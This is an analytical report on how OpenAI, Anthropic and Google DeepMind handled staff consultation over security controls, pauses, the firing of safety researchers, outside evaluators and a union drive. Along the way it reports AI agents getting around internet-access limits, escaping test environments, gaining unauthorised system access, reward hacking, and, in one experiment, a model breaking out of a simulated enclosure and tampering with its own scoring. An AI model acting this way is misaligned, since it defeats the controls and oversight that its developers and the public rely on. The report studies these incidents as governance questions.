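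Soon afterwards, in August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, then its unreleased flagship model, had reached the critical level of hacking ability. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet its strengthened security controls, Reuters reported at the time.

Sottiaux reassigned a quarter of the production engineers in the same month. OpenAI also restricted access to sensitive research. It had kept much of its research documentation on Slack and the code-sharing service GitHub, and some employees feared that a determined intruder could find important details there.

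OpenAI announced a broader pause in September, after an agent in a training run got around limits on its internet access. The company said it would pause other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume only when confident that it had additional safeguards. Work resumed on 1 October, about a week after the announcement.

None of the accounts of these measures cited here reports that OpenAI asked the affected staff for their views, before or after. This doesn't prove that nobody asked, since managers may well have talked to team leaders about which engineers to move, and reporters had little reason to mention it. But there is no public sign of a draft rule, a comment period or a revision in response to objections.

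The lack of consultation matters more for some of these controls than for others. Nobody would expect a company to consult staff before stopping a training run that had just got around its restrictions. OpenAI had more time to decide about the engineers, and could have asked them which security holes they already knew about and which of their projects could safely wait. It could also have consulted researchers during the September pause about the conditions for resuming work, since they would have to carry them out.

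There is equally little evidence of compliance. In the sources cited here, OpenAI has not published a count of breaches of the Astra conditions, a record of what the reassigned engineers fixed, or an audit of the pause. An audit of the pause would be especially interesting because a company can stop a large training run centrally, but a ban on tool use by its most capable models could affect many small experiments. A researcher in a hurry could decide that a particular script didn't count as a tool, or that a slightly older model wasn't among the most capable.

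Two episodes show that at least some of the controls addressed real risks. In July 2026 three researchers from the security firm Hacktron AI used a model from one of OpenAI's rivals to break into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts. From there they gained access to some internal systems, including the company's main code repository. If every employee's account gives access to much of the code, a thief needs to compromise only one account, so narrower access limits the damage.

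In the other episode, the Justice Department said on 13 October that federal agents had arrested a man who was then an OpenAI engineer and charged him with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. A court filing also alleges that he used an AI tool meant for employees to find internal documents about executives' travel. The charges remain allegations. If they are true, the usual restrictions on source code would not have stopped him, but limiting what the internal tool could retrieve might have.

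### The release that OpenAI shelved

OpenAI's management acted on its researchers' warnings at least once. The company had planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October 2026. It shelved the release after its researchers raised safety concerns, *The Wall Street Journal* reported on 28 September. In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within its permissions, according to Reuters' account of that report.

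OpenAI gave up a lot by making this decision, because it faces close competition. The decision is the best evidence in the OpenAI case that insiders can change an outcome, and it counts against the idea that the company's safety process is only for show.

One likely reason this warning worked when others had failed is that the researchers had test results for a particular model shortly before its planned release. Management already had to decide whether to approve the release, and the concern bore directly on that decision. Acting on the older warnings about wide access would have meant changing how the whole company worked, and management had no deadline for responding to them.

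The timing may explain just as much. By late September, government officials were scrutinizing OpenAI because of the Hugging Face attack, and the company had just paused work on its most capable models. The two employees who wrote about poor monitoring did so before any of this happened. Nobody can know whether the same test results would have stopped a release in the spring. The decision is also weak evidence of whether people obey rules that management consults them about, since the researchers were giving evidence about a model, not commenting on a control over their own work.

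### Why OpenAI fired three safety researchers

Days later the company was in a public dispute with Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, the evaluation nonprofit that OpenAI brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Balesni had also worked on the investigation, and Wang had co-led a programme on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

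Mint carries *The Wall Street Journal*'s account of how the dispute developed. Current models write out their reasoning step by step, in what researchers call a chain of thought, which gives people a partial view of what a model is planning. During the summer, some AI company workers were discussing new designs in which models would write out less of their reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid that change. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel whose two dozen members included the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

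By August, Balesni and others had written a similar proposal. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He also says he sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets, after OpenAI authorised him to speak with Greenblatt about it.

Meanwhile, staff disagreed about how much METR should see. According to the company, Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outside groups from viewing OpenAI's intellectual property. Korbak says he argued internally that METR would not get enough access. OpenAI settled on a limited inquiry and put Korbak on the team that worked with METR. METR hired Greenblatt as a contractor to help read the logs. Korbak communicated with Greenblatt on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

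On 1 September the news site The Information published a story claiming that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI opened a leak investigation within weeks. Its security staff called in several employees, including the three researchers, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Investigators found that some of them had set their Signal messages to disappear. A week later OpenAI summoned all three to simultaneous meetings and fired them.

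OpenAI says the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information and that it did not punish them for speaking out. Its research leaders said in a statement, which appears in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, that the investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers' letter described and that the company had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. OpenAI also told Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations, but it did not disclose the specific reasons for the dismissals.

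The researchers deny leaking anything, and Greenblatt denies passing confidential information to reporters. They say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, which was his job. In his post, quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he said he believed the real reason was that he had spent months warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' thinking. Balesni wrote in a post, quoted in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), that OpenAI said he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations.

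Wang says OpenAI told her that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's e-mail. The company had given her that access for recruiting. She says that she asked the company to remove it nearly a year earlier and that the IT department failed to do so. By her account, she then opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the *Journal* that the company had no problem with the access itself, which leaves the public without a specific reason for her dismissal.

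If Wang is right about the IT department, the access control failed because the company didn't do its part. An employee who reports that she has too much access is doing what a security department should want. Regular checks of who still needs each permission would have caught the problem without relying on her.

Much of the rest depends on whether the policies were clear. OpenAI says they were, while Korbak and colleagues write that the Hugging Face investigation was unprecedented and that the company was developing its internal policies as it went. Both could be right, because a rule against sharing model designs with outsiders may be clear to most employees and still leave a researcher unsure what to tell an investigator the company has invited in.

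OpenAI says it had not approved Signal, though this was not its only reason for the dismissals. Korbak calls disappearing messages a basic security practice in Silicon Valley. They make it harder for a thief to read old conversations, but they also remove the record that could show whether Korbak kept to the rules. Employers therefore have a good reason to require staff to discuss sensitive work on a system that keeps messages. That requirement would also protect honest employees, provided the company had told them about it.

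Public evidence cannot settle whether OpenAI's stated reason was a pretext. People are suspicious because the three were dismissed simultaneously and without written reasons, and all three had pressed for more cooperation on safety. However, the company's research leaders publicly agreed with the researchers that it must help preserve people's ability to monitor models. The letter also mentions a petition for slower AI development that 394 OpenAI employees signed, and none of the accounts cited here links a dismissal to signing it. This is only modest evidence in OpenAI's favour, because a company might tolerate a petition and still punish private contact with outsiders.

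Korbak told the *Journal* that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outside groups and to raise safety concerns. He is not a neutral witness, and nobody has published a survey of OpenAI staff that would test his claim. Such fear would still be natural, whoever is right about the dismissals. OpenAI promised to be extremely forgiving of good-faith mistakes, but employees who don't know which rule the three broke can't tell whether their own conduct would count as a good-faith mistake.

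### Confidentiality and outside assessors

The dispute shows a conflict between two controls that OpenAI has good reason to want. One keeps sensitive information among as few people as possible. The other brings in embedded evaluators, outside safety assessors who work inside the company with nearly the same access as employees, because outsiders may notice problems the company has missed or would prefer to ignore. An employee who serves as the assessors' contact must decide, often in the middle of a conversation, how much they need to know, and risks weakening the assessment by sharing too little or losing his job by sharing too much.

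Someone has to decide in advance what staff may share with outsiders. Under Anthropic's agreement with METR, for example, staff should share information except in listed categories such as model designs. Korbak wants companies to write clear rules for dealing with auditors, and in their joint letter all three ask OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

OpenAI had already run a small pilot in which researchers from METR and Redwood Research worked inside the company to assess its safety systems. When OpenAI announced the pilot in October, METR said that the company had redacted some of the findings it could share. Altman had promised more on 12 September, saying that independent evaluators would get access like that of employees.

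OpenAI began another pilot programme on 16 November, signing agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the assessors may see some of the resources that OpenAI's own researchers use, such as source code and training data. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), critics said the terms fall far short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack.

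thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms at length. They vary a good deal:

| Assessor | Subject of the first assessment | Limits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against the company, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the survey METR had proposed |
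| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on models used only inside the company |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings published |

Apollo's terms have the most to do with staff. OpenAI has approved a list of employees who may speak with Apollo's team. If anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak with people who are not on the list.

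This does give employees some of the clarity that Korbak and his colleagues lacked. Researchers on the list know they may talk to Apollo, and everyone else knows to ask first. But employees can't tell Apollo about a neglected safeguard without the company finding out, which is a serious limit when the concern is about their own manager. The anonymous internal channel that California requires would help only if the concern met its high threshold.

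Apollo also can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. This rule is defensible because an employee can be mistaken and a published rumour can do damage, and a refusal would also be informative. But there may be no documents to confirm some of the most useful things staff know, such as that a team skips a check when a deadline is close.

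OpenAI says it developed the procedures with input from the assessors, who are bound by them. None of the accounts cited here mentions OpenAI similarly consulting the employees who must decide what to tell the assessors. Balesni says that in his last week he watched outside auditors negotiate with OpenAI over small improvements in access, and asked colleagues why they were having these conversations at all after Altman's public promise.

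thezvi points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. An assessor could find that a monitoring system works well in tests without learning whether engineers switch it off when it slows them down. OpenAI describes this as a first phase and expects to deepen the relationships, so a later one could include checks of compliance.

A court may see some of that evidence sooner. On the day OpenAI announced the four agreements, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company over the Hugging Face attack. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that he accuses OpenAI of ignoring or missing signs that its agents had escaped from the test environment before the attack, and that he blames an internal culture that puts growth and speed above safety. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out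 for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. If the case goes ahead, Bonta's lawyers could demand the employees' warnings, management's replies and the records of who followed the test rules.

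## Anthropic: a reporting channel, reassigned engineers and outside evaluators

Anthropic specifies in its Responsible Scaling Policy who must receive certain concerns and what must happen next, whereas nobody at OpenAI had to answer the two employees who warned about poor monitoring. The policy is a voluntary safety framework that Anthropic adopted in September 2023 and had revised eight times by July 2026.

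The policy deals with catastrophic risks from the company's models. Staff can report breaches of it and criticise the company's risk assessments before executives approve them. An engineer who simply finds an access rule clumsy has no clear way to raise that under either procedure.

### How staff report a breach

Employees can report a suspected breach anonymously or under their own names. Anthropic uses a commercial tool called NAVEX for anonymous reports, according to the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which reviewed the company's reporting rules. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lets employees send a report either to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, or to an executive who does not work under that officer. If the report is about the officer's conduct, at least one recipient must be a member of the board.

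Anthropic must then investigate promptly, correct the problem if the report proves true, and document the report and the findings. The board gets an update every quarter. If a substantiated report involves a material safety risk, the company must also notify the board promptly, and it may notify the public.

The quarterly updates cover reports that the company rejected as well as those it upheld, so an investigator can't keep a complaint from the directors by rejecting it. But Version 3.4 does not require anyone to tell employees the outcome of their reports, whereas California's SB 53 requires a monthly update to anyone who uses the internal channel it prescribes.

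The Responsible Scaling Officer's jobs can conflict. The officer approves decisions to develop and release models, interprets the policy when its text is unclear, and receives reports that somebody has broken it. Suppose an engineer thinks that Anthropic released a model without a required assessment. The officer probably approved that release, and may have decided that the policy did not require the assessment. It isn't clear whether the engineer's report would count as a report about the officer's conduct. If it doesn't, the engineer has to know to choose the other executive. Version 3.4 also has no special route for reports about the chief executive, who shares the final decision on risk with the officer.

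Anthropic's (2026) public log of changes to the policy records that the company released new reporting rules to staff in February 2026 and published them on 24 March. The rules let staff ask informally whether something might be a violation. They also added reporting channels and took account of version 3.0 of the policy, which came out on 24 February.

An informal question is much easier to raise than an accusation. A researcher who doesn't know whether a skipped test breaks the policy can find out without naming a colleague, and the company may discover that a rule is confusing before anyone breaks it. The informal channel could therefore be more useful for compliance than the formal one. The log doesn't show how often staff have used either.

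AIWI stresses that the reporting rules cover only breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic handles other misconduct and breaches of law under separate policies, which it had not published when AIWI wrote. However, the channel seems to be open to more people than California's whistleblower section, which leaves out contractors, because research partners and evaluation organisations can apparently use it too.

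Staff also have less to report than before. In the same month that it widened the reporting channel, Anthropic used version 3.0 to replace some of its firmest promises with public goals that it describes as nonbinding, and missing one of those goals is not a breach. Staff can still report broken procedures. For example, switching off an important safeguard described in the latest risk report without ever disclosing the change would be a breach, because version 3.4 requires Anthropic to keep to such descriptions or report noteworthy deviations.

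These reports may also have weaker legal protection. In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) says that it addresses laws such as SB 53 through other documents, including the Frontier Compliance Framework. An employee who reports a breach of only the Responsible Scaling Policy may therefore have to rely on the company's own promise not to retaliate. Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns publicly.

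Neither the policy nor the log of changes gives the number of staff reports or their outcomes. The closest information in the log is an October 2024 review of the company's own compliance, in which Anthropic admitted to four shortfalls. It had finished one round of model evaluations three days late, changed some test tasks without updating the policy, left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and failed to design one set of tests around a required safety margin. The company judged that all four posed minimal risk, but did not say whether employees had reported any of them.

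After the late evaluations, Anthropic lengthened the interval between rounds from three months to six. It said the shorter deadline had forced teams to put frequent testing ahead of thorough testing. Anthropic may have been learning from the people who carry out the rule, or it may have just extended a deadline it had missed. What the testing teams said at the time would help show which, but Anthropic has not published it with the review.

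### Who comments before a risk decision

Every three to six months Anthropic publishes a risk report that describes the dangers of its models, the safeguards in place, and whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. Anthropic's own experts write a draft, and the company must then ask for "comprehensive internal feedback" on gaps in the evidence or the method. The report and the feedback go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who decide whether the assessment is adequate and how to proceed with developing or releasing models. They then send their decision, the report and the feedback to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects some of Anthropic's directors.

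The board and the trust therefore usually hear about a decision after executives have made it. But they must approve the report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds little to the danger other developers already create.

This is real consultation, at least on paper, because staff comment while the report can still change. The main weakness is that the company "may" use their feedback to improve the report but does not have to explain why it rejected an objection. But executives know that the directors will also receive the objections, which gives them some reason to take a well-argued one seriously.

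The policy doesn't specify which employees, or how many, the company must ask. The company asks them about the case for a model's safety. A researcher could usefully point out that colleagues are bypassing a safeguard described in the draft, but the procedure was not designed to find out how a control affects the people who work under it.

Anthropic had previously promised to share the full, unredacted reports with all employees who have regular clearance. In July 2026, version 3.4 reduced this requirement to at least 200 employees, while the others receive a version with minimal redactions. The company says some information matters to the risk assessment but is too sensitive to share so widely, especially as the company grows.

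That is a reasonable security argument, but the change weakens a check on the company. Anthropic must obtain an outside review when a report covers models above a certain level of ability and the public version omits too much for a reader to judge the conclusions. The policy relies on employees who have seen the full report to object if management wrongly treats the public version as detailed enough. Fewer people can now compare the two versions. Two hundred people is still a large group, but the policy does not specify who chooses them.

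### The decision to drop the pledge to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risks below acceptable levels. Version 3.0 ended that commitment. The company still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead and cannot make a strong argument that the risk is contained, or if all its relevant competitors have stronger protection than it does. It also says it may pause in other circumstances if it thinks best.

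Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one Anthropic executive argued it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, highlights another of the company's justifications. The old policy gave the company an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a danger threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause.

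Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, describes feeling that incentive himself in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026). He recalls enormous pressure to declare that the company's models lacked the relevant abilities, though he does not think the company made any unreasonable calls. He also warns that people who must implement a safeguard they consider unreasonable may work hard to meet its literal requirements while neglecting its purpose.

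These are the same problems that arise when a security rule takes up too much of an engineer's time, but here they affect a whole company. Karnofsky had argued for the change for about a year and is defending his own work, so his account is not neutral. Still, insiders rarely describe in public how a safety rule distorted the judgments it depended on.

It is only partly clear whether other staff had a say. Karnofsky mentions "a fair amount of discussion (particularly within the company)" about whether the new goals would motivate people as much as the threat of a pause had. He published this on the day of the release, so at least some of that discussion came earlier. He does not say whether anyone collected employees' objections or changed the text because of them. The company's announcement does not mention consulting staff, and the current policy does not require it. Under that policy,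 the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust.

There is better evidence that Anthropic consulted people about the goals that replaced the pledge, which are in its Frontier Safety Roadmap. Karnofsky writes that for each goal, he and his colleagues asked who would need to be involved and whether those people thought it was achievable. This resembles the arrangement at Harwood, where management set the goal and workers helped to choose the method. It could well produce goals that staff are able to meet, but we can't tell from it whether the same staff wanted to give up the pledge.

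Some employees had apparently taken the pledge seriously. In the comments on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one outsider writes that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding on the company. Karnofsky replies elsewhere in the discussion that he always expected large changes, and he points out in his post that the company could always revise the policy. But he accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

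If the commenter's account is accurate, Anthropic withdrew a promise that some of its staff had personally vouched for. Those staff might trust the next promise less, particularly if they had little influence over the change, but they might also agree with Karnofsky that the old policy was doing harm. The sources cited here include no survey of them.

Karnofsky also describes confusion about the level of security, known as ASL-3, that the old policy required. Some staff believed that even a technically skilled colleague with authorised access should be unable to steal model weights, while others thought the company was aiming lower. Even committed staff can't all comply with a standard if they disagree about what it requires. In May 2025 Anthropic changed the text so that the standard excluded threats from all sophisticated insiders, rather than only those working for a foreign state.

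The policy worked better for jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into ignoring its restrictions. Protecting against them required changes by many teams with different managers and priorities. The Responsible Scaling Officer met regularly with people from these teams, and everyone knew that the company's leaders had publicly backed the goal. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have reached the same level of protection without something very like the policy. He thinks it worked mainly because everyone knew of the leaders' support, so anyone who endangered the goal could expect resistance and a complaint to senior management. In his view, clear priorities and coordination mattered more than whether staff had helped to write the rule.

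### The security push of spring 2026

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) describes a company-wide effort to strengthen the company's defences, which its security team began to direct in early April 2026. The effort took priority over other work, including research, where necessary. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers temporarily stopped training models to work on safeguards and security, and product teams paused most new features.

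The post came out a month after Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests, but the company had moved the engineers before that disclosure. Anthropic gives no separate date for the move, but describes it as part of the effort that began in April and says that most teams had met the conditions for returning to their old jobs by early summer. OpenAI, by contrast, moved its engineers only after the Hugging Face attack.

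Anthropic says it acted when it did because its new Mythos model was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, staff were using autonomous agents on a scale that the older access and monitoring systems could not handle, and the company was building new infrastructure quickly.

Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before it could return to its previous work. This is a sensible way to run a staffing control because a team's return depends on what it has fixed rather than how long it has spent in the security department. It also gives engineers who miss their old projects a reason to finish, but they have an equally good reason to do the minimum that the criteria require and leave other weaknesses alone. Anthropic did not publish the criteria in its post or explain who checked that teams had met them, and the phrase "most teams" leaves unclear how many had not.

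The company doesn't mention asking the engineers for their views. Those views would have been useful because product engineers know the weak points of the systems they built, and these engineers may also have known which of their projects could not safely stop for three months.

During the same period, Anthropic reduced the number of people and automated programs with standing access to systems that hold model weights or customer data. Its computing clusters now block all outgoing network traffic unless somebody allows it, and internal services must verify each other's identity before communicating.

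Software enforces these measures, but blocking traffic by default can create a lot of extra work. If a researcher's program downloads a public dataset every night, it will stop working until somebody approves an exception. The researcher will probably wait an hour for approval, but if it takes a week, they may look for a machine that is still connected.

Anthropic seems to have been aware of this problem in 2024, when it published a nonbinding plan for its security measures. The plan included research tools that would be easy to use without direct access to model weights. Staff who needed direct access would get it temporarily, after giving a reason and obtaining approval.

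With version 3.0, Anthropic also announced a goal of keeping central records of all critical AI development work and using AI to search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by insiders, both human and AI. Such records could provide the evidence of compliance that is missing from most of these cases. They could also make some employees wonder whether an anonymous report would stay anonymous. Anthropic could reduce that worry by telling staff who may search the records and for what purpose.

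### The freeze on training environments

Another April 2026 control applied to the people who prepare material for training models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives a score for each attempt. A task and its scoring system make up an environment. If the scoring is faulty, the model can learn to cheat, which researchers call reward hacking.

By spring Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could check them. Automated monitors flagged suspicious ones, but a person had to judge each one, and faults accumulated faster than staff could handle them. The company also found that it had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning in some runs. It tries hard to avoid this because it could teach a model to hide what it is really doing.

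Anthropic responded by freezing all changes to its production environments for about a month. While the quality and monitoring teams rebuilt the underlying system, the company asked the staff who owned the environments to test and repair them. Every repaired environment needed a new certificate before anyone could use it in training again. During the freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems including reward hacking, broken tasks and faulty settings.

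There is no sign that the owners had a say in whether to have a freeze, but they did have time to fix their own work before the new checks applied. Many employees don't get that chance when a security rule takes effect. The freeze was probably easy to enforce, because a company can block changes to a central system.

The checks that depended on human judgment worked less well. Anthropic admits that reviewers sometimes dismissed the monitors' warnings as false alarms when the environments really were flawed, so those environments stayed in training longer than they should have. This is the most direct evidence of a control failing in the Anthropic case, but it doesn't show that anyone deliberately evaded the control. Reviewers may misjudge a real warning after seeing many false alarms, or be inclined to call it false because they are in a hurry.

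Anthropic is making warnings harder to dismiss. It also expects to work more closely with environment owners to make the warnings more accurate. Both steps seem necessary. Tightening the rules for dismissal alone would give reviewers more work for each false alarm without reducing the number of false alarms. The owners know how their tasks are supposed to work, so they can help reduce that number.

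Some evidence also suggests that the control addresses a real danger. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 of its own environments in which models had cheated or could have cheated. It then tested the model in simulations, with another model imitating the computer systems so that no real ones were at risk. The model tended to break out of its simulated enclosure and attack other systems, and would tamper with its own scoring. Neither the same model before this training nor several of the company's public models misbehaved as much.

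The experiment used only flawed environments, so it can't show how much harm a few of them would do in a normal training run. Anthropic suspects that its checks prevented worse incidents, and that flaws the checks missed may have contributed to the ones that happened. The first claim is hard to test from outside because it concerns incidents that didn't occur.

### Outside testers and reviewers

The spring effort left a large gap because Anthropic concentrated on its own systems and paid too little attention to evaluations, especially those run by other organisations. In the incidents it disclosed on 30 July, an outside tester's environment was connected to the internet by mistake. Anthropic watched some high-risk evaluations live, but for most it only had software review a sample of the records afterwards.

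After the incidents the company paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models, and briefly paused its own. It also stopped using higher-risk training environments for several weeks. It then asked every organisation that tests unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to commit to a set of practices:

- run tests in a sealed environment without internet access by default, and check the settings before each evaluation;
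- have the model look for ways out of the environment under close human supervision before testing begins;
- confirm that the task can actually be solved, since models often go beyond the intended limits when it can't;
- state in the instructions which targets and actions the model is allowed;
- monitor the model throughout, and stop the test if it exceeds those limits.

Anthropic says it follows the same practices internally and will refine them "in consultation with external partners". It made no equally general promise to consult its own employees. The difference may reflect bargaining power, because Anthropic can tell its staff to run the tests but cannot compel an outside organisation to do so. But employees also run evaluations and are just as likely to notice when a required check is impractical.

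The company is building software to stop its staff from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. This may not need much consultation if staff only do so by accident. But if some employees choose the weaker protections because the stronger ones interrupt their work, the company would do well to find that out before it locks the setting.

In August, Anthropic was also planning to work with METR on an independent review of the incidents. Their agreement has staff share information by default, which makes an employee's position much clearer than Korbak's was at OpenAI. The agreement is more open than OpenAI's terms with Apollo Research.

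Because the agreement makes an exception for model designs, an assessor might still miss an important change. If Anthropic adopted a design that revealed less of a model's reasoning, the kind at issue in the OpenAI dispute, the assessor would have to detect the change from the model's behaviour or rely on the company to mention it.

Under the Responsible Scaling Policy, when Anthropic needs an external review of a risk report, the reviewers must have no financial interest in the company, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve them. They see almost all of the report, although Anthropic may divide it among several reviewers. They may publish their criticisms but not confidential details such as a model's design, cost or size.

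Anthropic must also pay an outside party about once a year to check whether it has followed the policy's main procedures. OpenAI's pilot has no equivalent. A reviewer with access to the files could establish whether the company asked for internal feedback before each risk decision and whether the board received its quarterly updates on staff reports. But Anthropic limits the review to procedure, so the reviewer need not consider whether the feedback changed a decision or whether investigations of the staff reports reached the right conclusions. The company's log of policy changes, which runs to May 2026, lists no completed review.

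## Google DeepMind: petitions, staff letters and a union ballot

At OpenAI and Anthropic, management designed most of the channels through which staff can object to a decision. Some employees of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, want a union that the company would be legally required to bargain with, so that they have a channel that doesn't depend on management's goodwill.

The employees' dispute is about who may use Google's AI, especially the American and Israeli militaries, not about a safety or security rule that employees have to follow. The case can therefore show how much influence staff objections have, but not whether people comply better with a control after management consults them.

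### Petitions and town halls

In 2018 thousands of Google employees successfully petitioned against Project Maven, a Pentagon AI programme. Google gave up the work and published a commitment not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms. Mint's *Why Google DeepMind workers in UK are trying to unionise* reports that Google removed the commitment from its website in February 2025. Google could withdraw the commitment because it was voluntary, much as Anthropic later withdrew its pledge to pause.

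Later petitions achieved less. An anonymous DeepMind software developer said in The National's *Google workers demand union recognition over AI for Israeli military* (2026) that management had ignored two petitions, each with hundreds of signatures. The developer said employees who raised the subject at town halls with leaders got "non-answers", and attributed these to the corporate communications team.

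In April 2026 Google agreed to let the US Department of Defense use its models for classified work. More than 600 employees opposed the deal in an open letter. The deal lets the department use the technology for any lawful purpose, according to Engadget's *Google’s Pentagon AI deal reportedly drove the DeepMind team to unionize*. It rules out domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but reportedly gives Google no right to veto the government's decisions.

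Google spokeswoman Jenn Crider said at the time that the company was proud to support national security and remained committed to those two limits. LBC's *Google agrees to talks with UK DeepMind staff over calls to unionise* reports that Google also says it weighs the benefits of its work against the risks before signing a government contract.

The claim that management ignored its staff may be too strong. Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech* quotes another employee, who mentioned being told repeatedly by DeepMind's leaders that the work had only administrative uses. The employee did not accept this as a justification, but it was an answer. Management may have considered the objections and disagreed with them, but employees can't easily tell this from being ignored without a written reply that gives reasons.

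### From a members' vote to the arbitration committee

In May 2026 the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and a second union, Unite, asked Google to recognise them as the representatives of DeepMind's London staff. In a vote of CWU members at DeepMind, 98% had backed the request. (The union dates the vote to May, Engadget to April.) Only people who had already joined the union voted, not DeepMind's employees in general (Fortune, 2026), and the accounts cited here don't give the number who voted.

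Computer Weekly lists the campaigners' demands:

- an end to the use of Google's AI by the Israeli and US militaries;
- the return of the abandoned commitment on weapons and surveillance;
- an independent body to oversee ethics;
- a right for each employee to refuse to contribute to a project on moral grounds.

Google had ten working days to respond. It declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but offered to meet them through Acas, a state-backed conciliation service, and said it valued the "constructive and direct dialogue" it had with employees. This opened a period of 20 working days for talks, which the two sides could extend (Muvija M, 2026, *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body*).

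The company also wrote to its staff that joining a union would not affect how it treated them, and that the talks could lead to a vote open to every eligible employee, according to *Pobuna u Googleovu AI carstvu* on the Croatian site tportal. Google had a fair point about the vote, because a formal ballot would include the many people the CWU had not asked.

The talks failed, and on 12 November, nearly six months after Google's offer, the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the public body that decides such disputes in Britain. The magazine WIRED saw the application, and Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026) summarises WIRED's report. John Chadfield, the CWU's national officer for technology, told WIRED that management had left the matter to its human resources and labour relations staff, who treated it as "an administrative box-ticking exercise".

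Google spokesperson Tom Hewett disputed this. He said the company respected employees' right to make an informed decision about joining a union, had listened to both supporters and opponents, and had acted in good faith from the start. He added that it had communicated openly with employees and the unions throughout and would continue to take part constructively.

Nobody has published a record of the meetings, so an outsider can't tell whether anything the unions said could have changed Google's position. The choice of human resources managers as negotiators is weak evidence against the company, because the unions had formally asked to bargain over pay, hours and holiday, which human resources departments normally handle. But the campaigners cared most about military contracts, which a human resources manager has no power to cancel. Employees could have felt that nobody had listened even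 if both sides met in good faith.

The application asks the committee to confirm that the unions have enough support for a ballot whose result would bind the company. Bot Mutiny reports that about 1,000 people in product-focused roles would be covered. Steinhorn (2026) puts the number at 1,200 in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*. Her article of 1 December describes the vote as still to come and gives no date for it.

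She also writes that the unions will win if more people vote yes than no, and that organisers hope for a turnout above 50%. If 601 of the 1,200 voted, 301 yes votes would be enough, or about a quarter of the staff the unions would then represent. Google would still have to bargain with the unions, but it could reasonably ask whether the other staff shared the campaigners' views on military work.

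The process can be slow, and unions can lose. The CWU applied in May 2025 to represent staff at an Apple shop in Cambridge, and in June 2026 the Central Arbitration Committee declared that the union was not entitled to recognition (*Recognition Decision*, 2026). A law that took effect in April 2026 simplified the procedure, so DeepMind's case may move faster.

### What recognition would and would not give

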